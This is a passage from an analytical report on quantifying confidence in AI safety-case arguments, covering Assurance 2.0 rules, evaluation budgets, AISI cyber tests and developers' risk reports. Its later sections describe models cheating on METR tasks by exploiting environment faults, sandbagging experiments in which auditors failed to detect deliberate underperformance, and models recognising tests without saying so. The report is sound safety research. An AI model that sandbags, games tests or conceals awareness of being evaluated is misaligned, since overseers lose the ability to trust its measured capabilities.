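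Sum of doubts: P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(W)) + (1 − P(S₁)) + … + (1 − P(Sₙ))]

Both rules treat the conclusion as true only if the side-claim and every sub-claim are true. The product rule also assumes that the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum of doubts doesn't need it, because the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of each claim's chance of being false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, rightly describe the result of the sum-of-doubts rule as a lower bound on confidence that also holds for correlated claims.

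Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to their argument that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It has seven components: three sub-claims that rest on evidence, a side-claim about each piece of evidence, and the side-claim that nothing delays the steps. With invented confidences between 60% and 90%, the product is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

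The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts bound is below zero, and Barrett and colleagues round it up to zero. A lower bound of zero is uninformative because the probability of any claim is at least zero.

Barrett and colleagues then calculated that to reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, whichever rule she uses. They doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about what people and companies will do.

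### Longer arguments and larger harms

Seven components make up only a small part of a safety case. If an argument had 30 independent components, each held with 99.3% confidence, confidence in the conclusion would be 0.993³⁰, or about 81%. To get back to 95%, the developer would need about 99.83% confidence in each component. For the claim that a model was not sandbagging, this means being wrong in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 such judgements, and nobody has made nearly enough of them to know whether they are that reliable.

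Even 95% may be far too low when the possible harm is very large. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple formula for this, in which P is confidence in the argument:

Overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is to limit the chance of an event with a thousand or more deaths to one in ten million per year. Suppose the argument shows that the system meets this objective, but the chance is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the objective, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A developer would need 99.99% confidence just to bring that part of the risk down to one in ten million.

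The rules also penalise careful writers, because every new claim with any doubt lowers the total. Suppose a writer has 90% confidence in the side-claim "the test is adequate", then splits it into claims about the tasks, the threshold, elicitation and sandbagging, and gives each 95%. The product is about 81%, although she has learned nothing bad about the model. Perhaps the original 90% was too generous, or the four claims are not independent. Assurance 2.0 lets people correct such results by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these corrections are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce.

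### How much a test result adds

Reviewers can be very confident in a claim for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the case. If a model is small and old, they may have been 95% sure that it was harmless before anyone tested it. Assurance 2.0 therefore also considers the weight of evidence, which is how much the evidence changes confidence in the claim. P(C) is confidence in the claim before the evidence, and P(C | E) is confidence after it. Barrett and colleagues give two measures:

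Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Eells(C, E) = P(C | E) − P(C)

Suppose a low score is five times as likely from a model that can't help attackers as from one that can. The table shows how a low score changes the confidence of reviewers who start out unsure and of reviewers who are already convinced.

| | Unsure reviewers | Convinced reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the test | 50% | 95% |
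| Confidence after a low score | 83% | 99% |
| Eells measure | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Keynes measure (natural logarithm) | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The already convinced reviewers end up more confident, but very little of that confidence comes from the test, which is equally good in both columns. Bloomfield and Rushby also use a measure proposed by Good, the logarithm of the factor of five, which doesn't depend on what reviewers thought beforehand. That factor would shrink if capable models often scored low because of weak prompts or sandbagging.

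A second result adds most when it would be surprising after the first result alone but unsurprising if the claim is true. For results E₁ and E₂, the second multiplies confidence by

P(C | E₁ ∧ E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose the unsure reviewers, now 83% confident, ask for another test, on which an incapable model would score low 99% of the time. If the evaluators rerun the same tasks with the same prompts, a capable model that scored low the first time will probably do so again, say 95% of the time. A second low score then raises confidence only to 84%. If another team fine-tunes the model first, perhaps only 20% of the capable models that scored low before would do so again. A low score then raises confidence to 96%.

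The same questions are useful without numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) asks whether each result is more expected if a claim is true than if it is false, and grades the answer in words. For the part of the safety case about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, the reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models do not reliably show the behaviours in the tests. They found only weak support for the claim that most readers of a safety case care about, which is that the models lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

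### No successes in 50 attempts

Evaluators can get some probabilities by counting. Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all of 50 independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 5.8%, so the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is 5.8%. The 95% is how often the statistical method gives a correct bound, and isn't a degree of belief that the model is safe. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 consecutive failures, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

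An attacker may also try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each attempt has a 5.8% chance, it is 99.75%. A model with a 5.8% success rate could fail all 50 evaluation runs and still be almost certain to succeed at least once for an attacker who tries 100 times.

How much retrying helps depends on the attack. Someone looking for vulnerabilities in software on their own computer can retry for as long as they can pay for the model, and may be able to check each answer automatically, but someone attacking a live network may set off an alarm on the first failure. Attempts may also not be independent. A model that solves 1% of 100 tasks on average could solve one task every time and the other 99 never, so retrying those 99 wouldn't help.

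More runs don't make up for poor elicitation, either. Three thousand failures with a bad prompt give a precise estimate of the model's success rate with that prompt, but they don't show how often it would succeed with a better one.

### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method for judgements that counting can't settle, such as whether executives would take a profitable product offline. In this method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They assigned the instances to 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, and set the model to give varied answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more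 weight to instances whose answers changed least between rounds.

In the first test, the panel gave probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasters', meaning that they more closely matched how often events happened. This is impressive because the people could sometimes use more than six months of later news. But calibration is only part of good forecasting. If 40% of the events happened, someone who answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which events to expect. The panel did tend to avoid extreme probabilities.

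Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel for the probability that each of the template's eight defeaters was valid. It gave 19% for the defeater that a scheming model might resist fine-tuning. The other seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and repeating the process ten times changed them little.

That narrow range is suspicious because the seven defeaters have little in common. They include secret attack methods, commercial pressure on evaluators and an attacker's private training data. The model may rate any reasonable-sounding objection at about two-thirds. Repeating the process can't rule this out, and agreement among 50 instances is weak evidence when they share the same training. The weighting makes this worse by giving more weight to instances whose answers stay the same, whether or not those answers are right. Success on Metaculus may not carry over, because its questions have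 known outcomes, while most of the defeaters will never be resolved.

If the eight estimates were correct and independent, the chance that none of the defeaters holds would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, since they expect a developer to remove or reduce most of these doubts before relying on the safety case.

A later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), uses a panel of human experts as well as a simulated one. The human experts do calibration exercises, and people with forecasting experience question their reasons before the experts revise their estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites a study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but had a positive bias.

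The simulated panel's disagreements may be more useful than its averages. On the Metaculus questions, the instances tended to disagree more when the answer was wrong, although the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). A developer could run the panel cheaply on every claim and refer the claims that cause disagreement to human experts.

### Two tests with a shared failure

Running more tests may not let a developer avoid these judgements, because the tests may fail for the same reason. Suppose two test suites would each miss a dangerous capability 5% of the time. If the misses are independent, both suites miss it 0.25% of the time. But the same team may have written the prompts for both. Suppose poor elicitation makes both suites miss the capability 4% of the time, accounting for four of each suite's five percentage points. The table gives the probabilities for a model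 that has the capability.

| Elicitation | How often this happens | Chance that each suite misses | Contribution to both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| Adequate | 96% | About 1% | 0.01% |
| Overall | 100% | 5% | About 4% |

The probability that both suites miss the capability is now about 16 times what it would be if they were independent, although each suite's own miss rate is unchanged.

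In a plain argument tree, the two results sit in separate boxes under the same claim. No line runs between them, so a reader has no way to see that they share a cause. A Bayesian network can display it. This is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing depends on another:

- Capability → result of suite A
- Capability → result of suite B
- Elicitation → result of suite A
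- Elicitation → result of suite B

Each node has a table of probabilities, and software can recalculate the rest when someone changes a value. In this example, adding a third suite with the same prompts would leave the 4% unchanged, because poor elicitation would make that suite miss too. Ensuring adequate elicitation would reduce the chance that both suites miss to about 0.01%. The developer should therefore spend her money on elicitation, which she could not have worked out from the tree.

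Bloomfield and Rushby build a similar network for ordinary software testing. In their first argument tree, they assume without evidence that the test oracle, which judges whether a test has succeeded, is correct. In the network, faulty software passes the tests 33% of the time, partly because the oracle is unreliable. When they add a check that the specification is suitable for testing, the figure falls to 13%. They made these probabilities up, and they think the main benefit of building the network is having to consider how the parts depend on each other.

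Software can't produce such a network from an argument tree, because the tree doesn't contain the dependencies. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise one method that tries, because its networks only copy the structure of the original argument. Someone has to suspect that the two suites share a weakness before anyone can add that dependency to the network.

### Implausible results

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines 12 of the many proposed ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway often took the inventors' own examples, changed a few values and checked whether the results still made sense. One example argues that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence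 in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. If a method like this were applied to an inability argument, confidence in the conclusion would barely fall even if the list of risk models was almost certainly incomplete.

Other methods gave high confidence to arguments with one very weak sub-claim among many strong ones. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors had usually supported their methods with an example that produced a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases.

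Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method is conservative, applies only to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound, and serves mainly to compare arguments. In the hazard example, they multiply by the confidence that the list is complete, so the result would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%. They add that reviewers would have rejected the second version before any calculation.

The claim to be conservative has since weakened. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, because these rules always give very low confidence in the top claim and largely ignore the argument's structure. They now choose a rule based on how the sub-claims relate to each other. The table applies several rules to three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

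| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product, with the later two at 89% and 95% given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Each supports the conclusion independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

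Bloomfield and Rushby still use the product for the detection and shutdown argument, because each step depends on the one before. They get 21.8% rather than Barrett and colleagues' 17% only because they leave out the side-claim about delays.

The weighted average is the riskiest choice for an inability argument. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest it for arguments that deal with hazards one at a time, and a developer could easily apply it to risk models. But attackers can choose their route. Suppose there are 20 equally weighted risk models, with 99% confidence that the AI system is harmless under each of the first 19 and 40% confidence under the last. The average is about 96%, but the chance that the system is harmless under all 20 can't be more than 40%.

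Bloomfield and Rushby would answer that a claim with 40% confidence should never have passed the review for soundness. That answer handles this example, but reviewers might well accept 20 claims with 95% confidence in each. The average confidence is then 95%, but if the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%.

Multiplying the doubts can also produce a lower confidence than one method gives alone. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse enough, and get 89.5%. Even a completely redundant second method should leave the 95% from testing unchanged.

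### Comparing doubts

The best reason to do these calculations is that they help people decide what to work on. In the seven-day argument, Barrett and colleagues considered two defeaters: attacks may go undetected for weeks, and executives may not follow the shutdown protocol under pressure. They assumed that refuting the first would raise confidence in the monitoring evidence from 60% to 85%, which would raise confidence in the conclusion from 17% to 25%. They assumed that refuting the second would raise confidence in the shutdown evidence from 80% to 90%, which would raise confidence in the conclusion from 17% to 20%.

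This ranking is more reliable than the totals. Under the product rule, refuting the first defeater multiplies confidence by 1.42 and refuting the second multiplies it by 1.13, whatever the values of the other components. An error in one of those other components would change the 17% but not the ranking.

Barrett and colleagues propose a formula for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. With equal weights, it adds the probability that a defeater holds to the gain from refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort of investigating it. For the first defeater, the probability is 0.75 and the gain is 0.08, so the gain hardly affects the score, though the formula could make more use of it. They recommend checking how sensitive the order is to the weights.

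Some reviewers may prefer words to percentages. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) propose a language in which people describe their confidence in ordinary terms. Each term stands for a fuzzy set, to which a value can partly belong, so 85% might be partly "high" and partly "very high". Users also write the rules for combining the terms, which others can inspect. These rules provide a way to carry a qualifier from one step to the next, which Toulmin's "presumably" lacked. Users still have to decide whether two tests are independent, because "very high" confidence in each doesn't protect against a shared error if both used the same bad prompts.

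## Experiments that test what a low score assumes

Most of the probabilities in those calculations were guesses, and experiments could replace some of them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how much AI models help novices in a laboratory, how far scores rise when evaluators spend more on a test, and how well people can spot a model that underperforms on purpose. The results bear on the side-claims that an inability argument needs, though none of these experiments tests a particular safety case.

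### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to watch them try something close to the real activity. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, as an inability argument requires.

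The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups.

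"No significant difference" means only that chance could easily produce a gap like the one observed, which is a much weaker claim than "no uplift". The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and also with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. There were so few successes that three more in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.38.

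The trial was also likely to miss a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference in that case.

Because the developer has the burden of proof, failing to detect uplift does little to support a safety case. The developer needs an upper limit on the uplift that is low enough to accept. A second analysis by Hong and colleagues comes closer to providing one. They pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) They also estimated about an 85% probability that the effect is positive.

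This result supports the claim that these AI systems did not triple novices' success on a typical task. It does not support the claim that they had no effect, and if anything it suggests that they had one. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial because completion rates were so low, so it deserves less trust than the analysis they registered in advance.

Some other outcomes also suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them. A test that counts only finished tasks would miss this progress, which could matter if an attacker has more than eight weeks.

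The trial left out parts of the real activity. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never joined the tasks into one continuous project. They also had limited skill with AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model.

The trial used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do. A developer could cite the trial in a safety case for one of those models, but for a model released in late 2026, the trial is mainly useful as a design to copy.

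### Tests that are easier than the real task

Leading models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks when the trial took place. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores may overestimate how useful a model is in a laboratory. Models that do well on tests but give only limited help are compatible with the side-claim that the tests represent the real activity, because a proxy task is allowed to be easier than the real one.

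A model that scores badly but still helps novices a great deal would be a counterexample to this side-claim. The trial could not have found one because it compared the best available models with no model at all, so it provides little evidence for or against the side-claim. To test it, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a group that uses a weak model.

The trial does weaken another side-claim, that the threshold is in the right place, at least when a developer sets it by expert judgement. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people with only the internet would complete the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12%, and the actual figure was 6.6%. If a developer had used 18.8% as its baseline, a model that raised completion from 6.6% to 18% would have appeared to give no uplift. The error ran the other way for growing cells,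 which was much easier for novices than expected.

Baselines for hacking have similar problems. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and these have few measured times. The threshold is therefore least certain for the hardest tasks, which seem most relevant to serious attacks.

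### Larger budgets and better tools

Experiments have tested the side-claim about elicitation, that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities, more thoroughly than any other. One easy way to try harder is to let the model work longer. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a model that reaches the cap fails the task even if it was making progress.

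McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these caps for six models on five benchmarks. They also let the models submit many answers per task and summarise their earlier work when it grew too long for the context window. The table shows how much scores rose between the largest budget in common use and the new one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
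|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the benchmark's own scale) |

The results behind the first two averages vary widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because the starting budget was already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who starts with a small budget has much more to gain from increasing it.

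Telling the models whether each answer was correct also raised their average gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's answers was right, which would overstate the ability of a model whose user can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Hackers often can tell, because they can see whether an exploit works, so this seems the fairer way to score a hacking test.

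The results for hacking are the most worrying. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving at that cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Under the template, evaluators who are worried about the most capable attackers should continue until further work brings little gain, and on this evidence 50 million tokens per attempt was not enough to reach that point.

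Weaker attackers could afford this too. An attempt under the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The non-expert in the template has up to $1,000, enough for about a hundred attempts at the average cost.

A better scaffold, the software around the model, can raise a score even more. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of programming problems. The model solved about 33% of them with a simple, uniform scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. Some of that difference may not carry over to other work, since people often build knowledge of the benchmark into the best scaffolds.

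Gains like these could undermine an argument based on the invented model's score of 9 out of 40 tasks, where the threshold was 16. A gain of 11.7 points would add about five tasks and bring the score to 14, still below the threshold. A gain of 29 points would add about twelve and bring it to 21. These gains come from other models and other tests, so they don't predict how much this model would improve, but they do show that a better setup can raise a score by enough to get from 9 to 16.

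Evaluators rarely make the same effort for every model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in a study and gave the others less attention. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved in some way, and treats the right amount of elicitation as an open question.

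These measurements weaken the elicitation side-claim wherever evaluators report a single score at a modest budget. A developer can strengthen the claim by plotting the score against the budget and showing that the curve has gone flat. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when, at the cap, the score is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A developer could include that number in the side-claim, and a reviewer could check it. On HealthBench, all six models pass this test within the usual budget.

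A flat curve still shows only that more tokens don't help with the tools the evaluators used. McFadyen and colleagues likewise caution that their own weak results might improve with another scaffold or another way of dividing the budget.

Reusing last year's token budget is particularly risky because newer models usually make better use of extra tokens, so a budget that was adequate for an old model may be much too small for its successor. AISI found that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same success rate on tasks that take about four hours. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

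### How long a result lasts

AISI has also built a practice network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps from the first survey of the network to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network and a second one. It finds that performance rose with the token budget without levelling off.

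Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, which finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed the second network, which simulates an industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first checkpoint had never completed it.

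The difference between 3 and 6 successes is weak evidence of a real improvement, because two equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least this large in about a third of such comparisons by chance. The results on the second network make a real improvement more plausible. The research organisation Epoch AI also describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than the early one, and says some people underrated the model because they were looking at the early version's benchmark results.

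A GSN context node that says only "Claude Mythos Preview" would allow the same confusion. The result weakens the side-claim that the tested and deployed models are the same in the ways that matter. A developer should identify the tested checkpoint and either repeat the test on the final one or explain why later changes don't affect the result.

No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded zero successes even for a model that can take over the whole network with a larger budget. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford that larger budget, so a claim about what attackers can do at a given cost may become false even if the model stays the same.

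Progress between models is also fast. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rising from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% on average. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could handle was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI thinks it is too early to say whether a faster trend has begun.

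Suppose a developer considers a model safe as long as it can handle only tasks shorter than eight hours, and the best current models can handle two-hour tasks. Models would reach the limit after two doublings, which would take 16 months at the older rate and about nine at the newer one. But AISI also estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the task length for current frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Anyone willing to pay for the larger budget could therefore exceed the limit immediately. A side-claim about the next year has to allow for both better models and larger budgets, and evaluators can easily measure the effect of a larger budget on the day of the test.

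The practice networks are easier than most real ones, because no defenders are watching and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. For an inability argument, a test that is too easy is safer than one that is too hard, because a model that fails on an undefended network, with ample tokens and good tools, is unlikely to succeed on a comparable network with defenders. If the model succeeds on the easy network, the developer can't use an inability argument and has to find another one, perhaps based on defences.

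### Three scores for one model

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the step from the test report to the score can fail, although this had seemed the safest step in the hacking template. METR tries to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software.

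The result depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first figure is about the same as for Claude Opus 4.6. The third is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

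If a developer had set a 50-hour limit, the model would pass comfortably under the usual rule and fail under the other two. All three figures come from the same attempts, so rerunning the test wouldn't show which figure to use. This weakens the template's assumption that only the tests' tasks and thresholds matter, because the scoring rule matters at least as much here. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

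The usual rule, which counts a solution by shortcut as a failure, makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work. In an inability argument, it errs in the dangerous direction by understating what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the failed tasks properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. In hacking tests, the rule may also record a failure when the model shows the very skill being tested, by exploiting a fault in the test environment. A cautious developer should report the score under every reasonable rule and base the inability claim on the highest, or redesign the tasks so that every rule gives the same score.

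METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well be right, but the support for the inability claim then comes from outside the test, so a safety case would need to argue for it separately. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

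### Detecting and removing sandbagging

A model that cheats to raise its score isn't trying to get a low one, so METR's result slightly strengthens the side-claim that the model wasn't sandbagging on those tasks. That result can't show how the same model would behave on a test of a more dangerous capability. The best available experiment suggests that developers don't have a reliable way to detect sandbagging.

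In that experiment, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to work out which ones did. At first the second team classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and one of the sandbaggers, so the only model it cleared was a sandbagger. When the team could also train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

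The experiment tested a hard case, because the first team was deliberately trying to fool the second. Sandbagging that arises by accident could be easier to notice, especially if a model reasons about it openly. The experiment also had only one detection team and a few models built from a single original, so it can't give a reliable error rate. Even so, experts' failure to find signs of sandbagging now looks like weak support for the side-claim.

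Removing sandbagging worked much better than detecting it. Further training on correct examples of the tested task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it is a poor detector, because a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, since the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do, whatever caused the increase.

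A developer could therefore replace the side-claim "the model was not sandbagging" with "the training would have removed any sandbagging". The new claim is easier to support because it is about a procedure rather than what goes on inside the model. This strengthens the case for fine-tuning before every important test, which Taylor and colleagues also recommend.

The evidence for the new side-claim is still limited. By the same kind of calculation as for repeated test failures, two successes out of two are compatible with a method that works only about 22% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also caution that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to correct than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. The training also worked only with examples of the same task, which is a problem if the developer has no correct examples of the dangerous work or doesn't want to produce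 any.

### Models that recognise a test

A model would have to recognise tests to sandbag only on them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The models' scores correspond to picking out the test from a pair of records, one of each kind, between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest scored highest.

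Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they consider the possibility unprompted. They regard their scores as an upper limit on awareness, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The models mistook ordinary conversations from some developers for tests more often than those from others, so a careless selection of records could change the ranking.

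A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. Evidence on how test awareness affects behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which changing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which the effect on the models' answers was small at most.

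Much of this research is about whether models behave well rather than whether they hide an ability. The two are related, but a model might behave more politely during a test without doing any worse at mathematics. So the results don't show that current models sandbag on dangerous capability evaluations, but they do weaken one reason to believe that the models don't. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. By the end of 2025 Taylor and colleagues wrote that frontier models already had many of the abilities it requires. Developers now have to argue that a model did not sandbag, whereas before they could argue that it was unable to.

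Reading what a model writes while it works gives only limited reassurance that it doesn't suspect a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test, and concluded that they were probably sometimes aware of it without saying so. A developer has to deal with any such mention as a defeater, but can infer little from its absence.

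*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Withholding the assessment would be the normal outcome in Assurance 2.0, whereas in a GSN diagram the developer could have written "the model did not recognise the test" as an assumption and continued the argument.

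## The arguments in AI developers' published safety documents

Developers publish most of their safety arguments in two kinds of document. A system card describes a new model and the tests it went through. A risk report covers a company's models together and assesses how much danger they pose. No system card or risk report from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind appears to use GSN, CAE or any other diagram notation. A reader has to reconstruct the argument in such a document to see which assumptions it relies on.

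### Numbered claims in a risk report

The chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to using an explicit notation. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic sets out the argument as eight numbered claims, two of which have numbered sub-claims. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an inability claim. Claims 2 to 4, that misalignment is unlikely or would do little harm, are closer to a trustworthiness argument, and Claims 5 and 6 rely on mitigation, as a control argument does. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a completeness claim and has its own section, whereas the hacking template had three such claims with no evidence.

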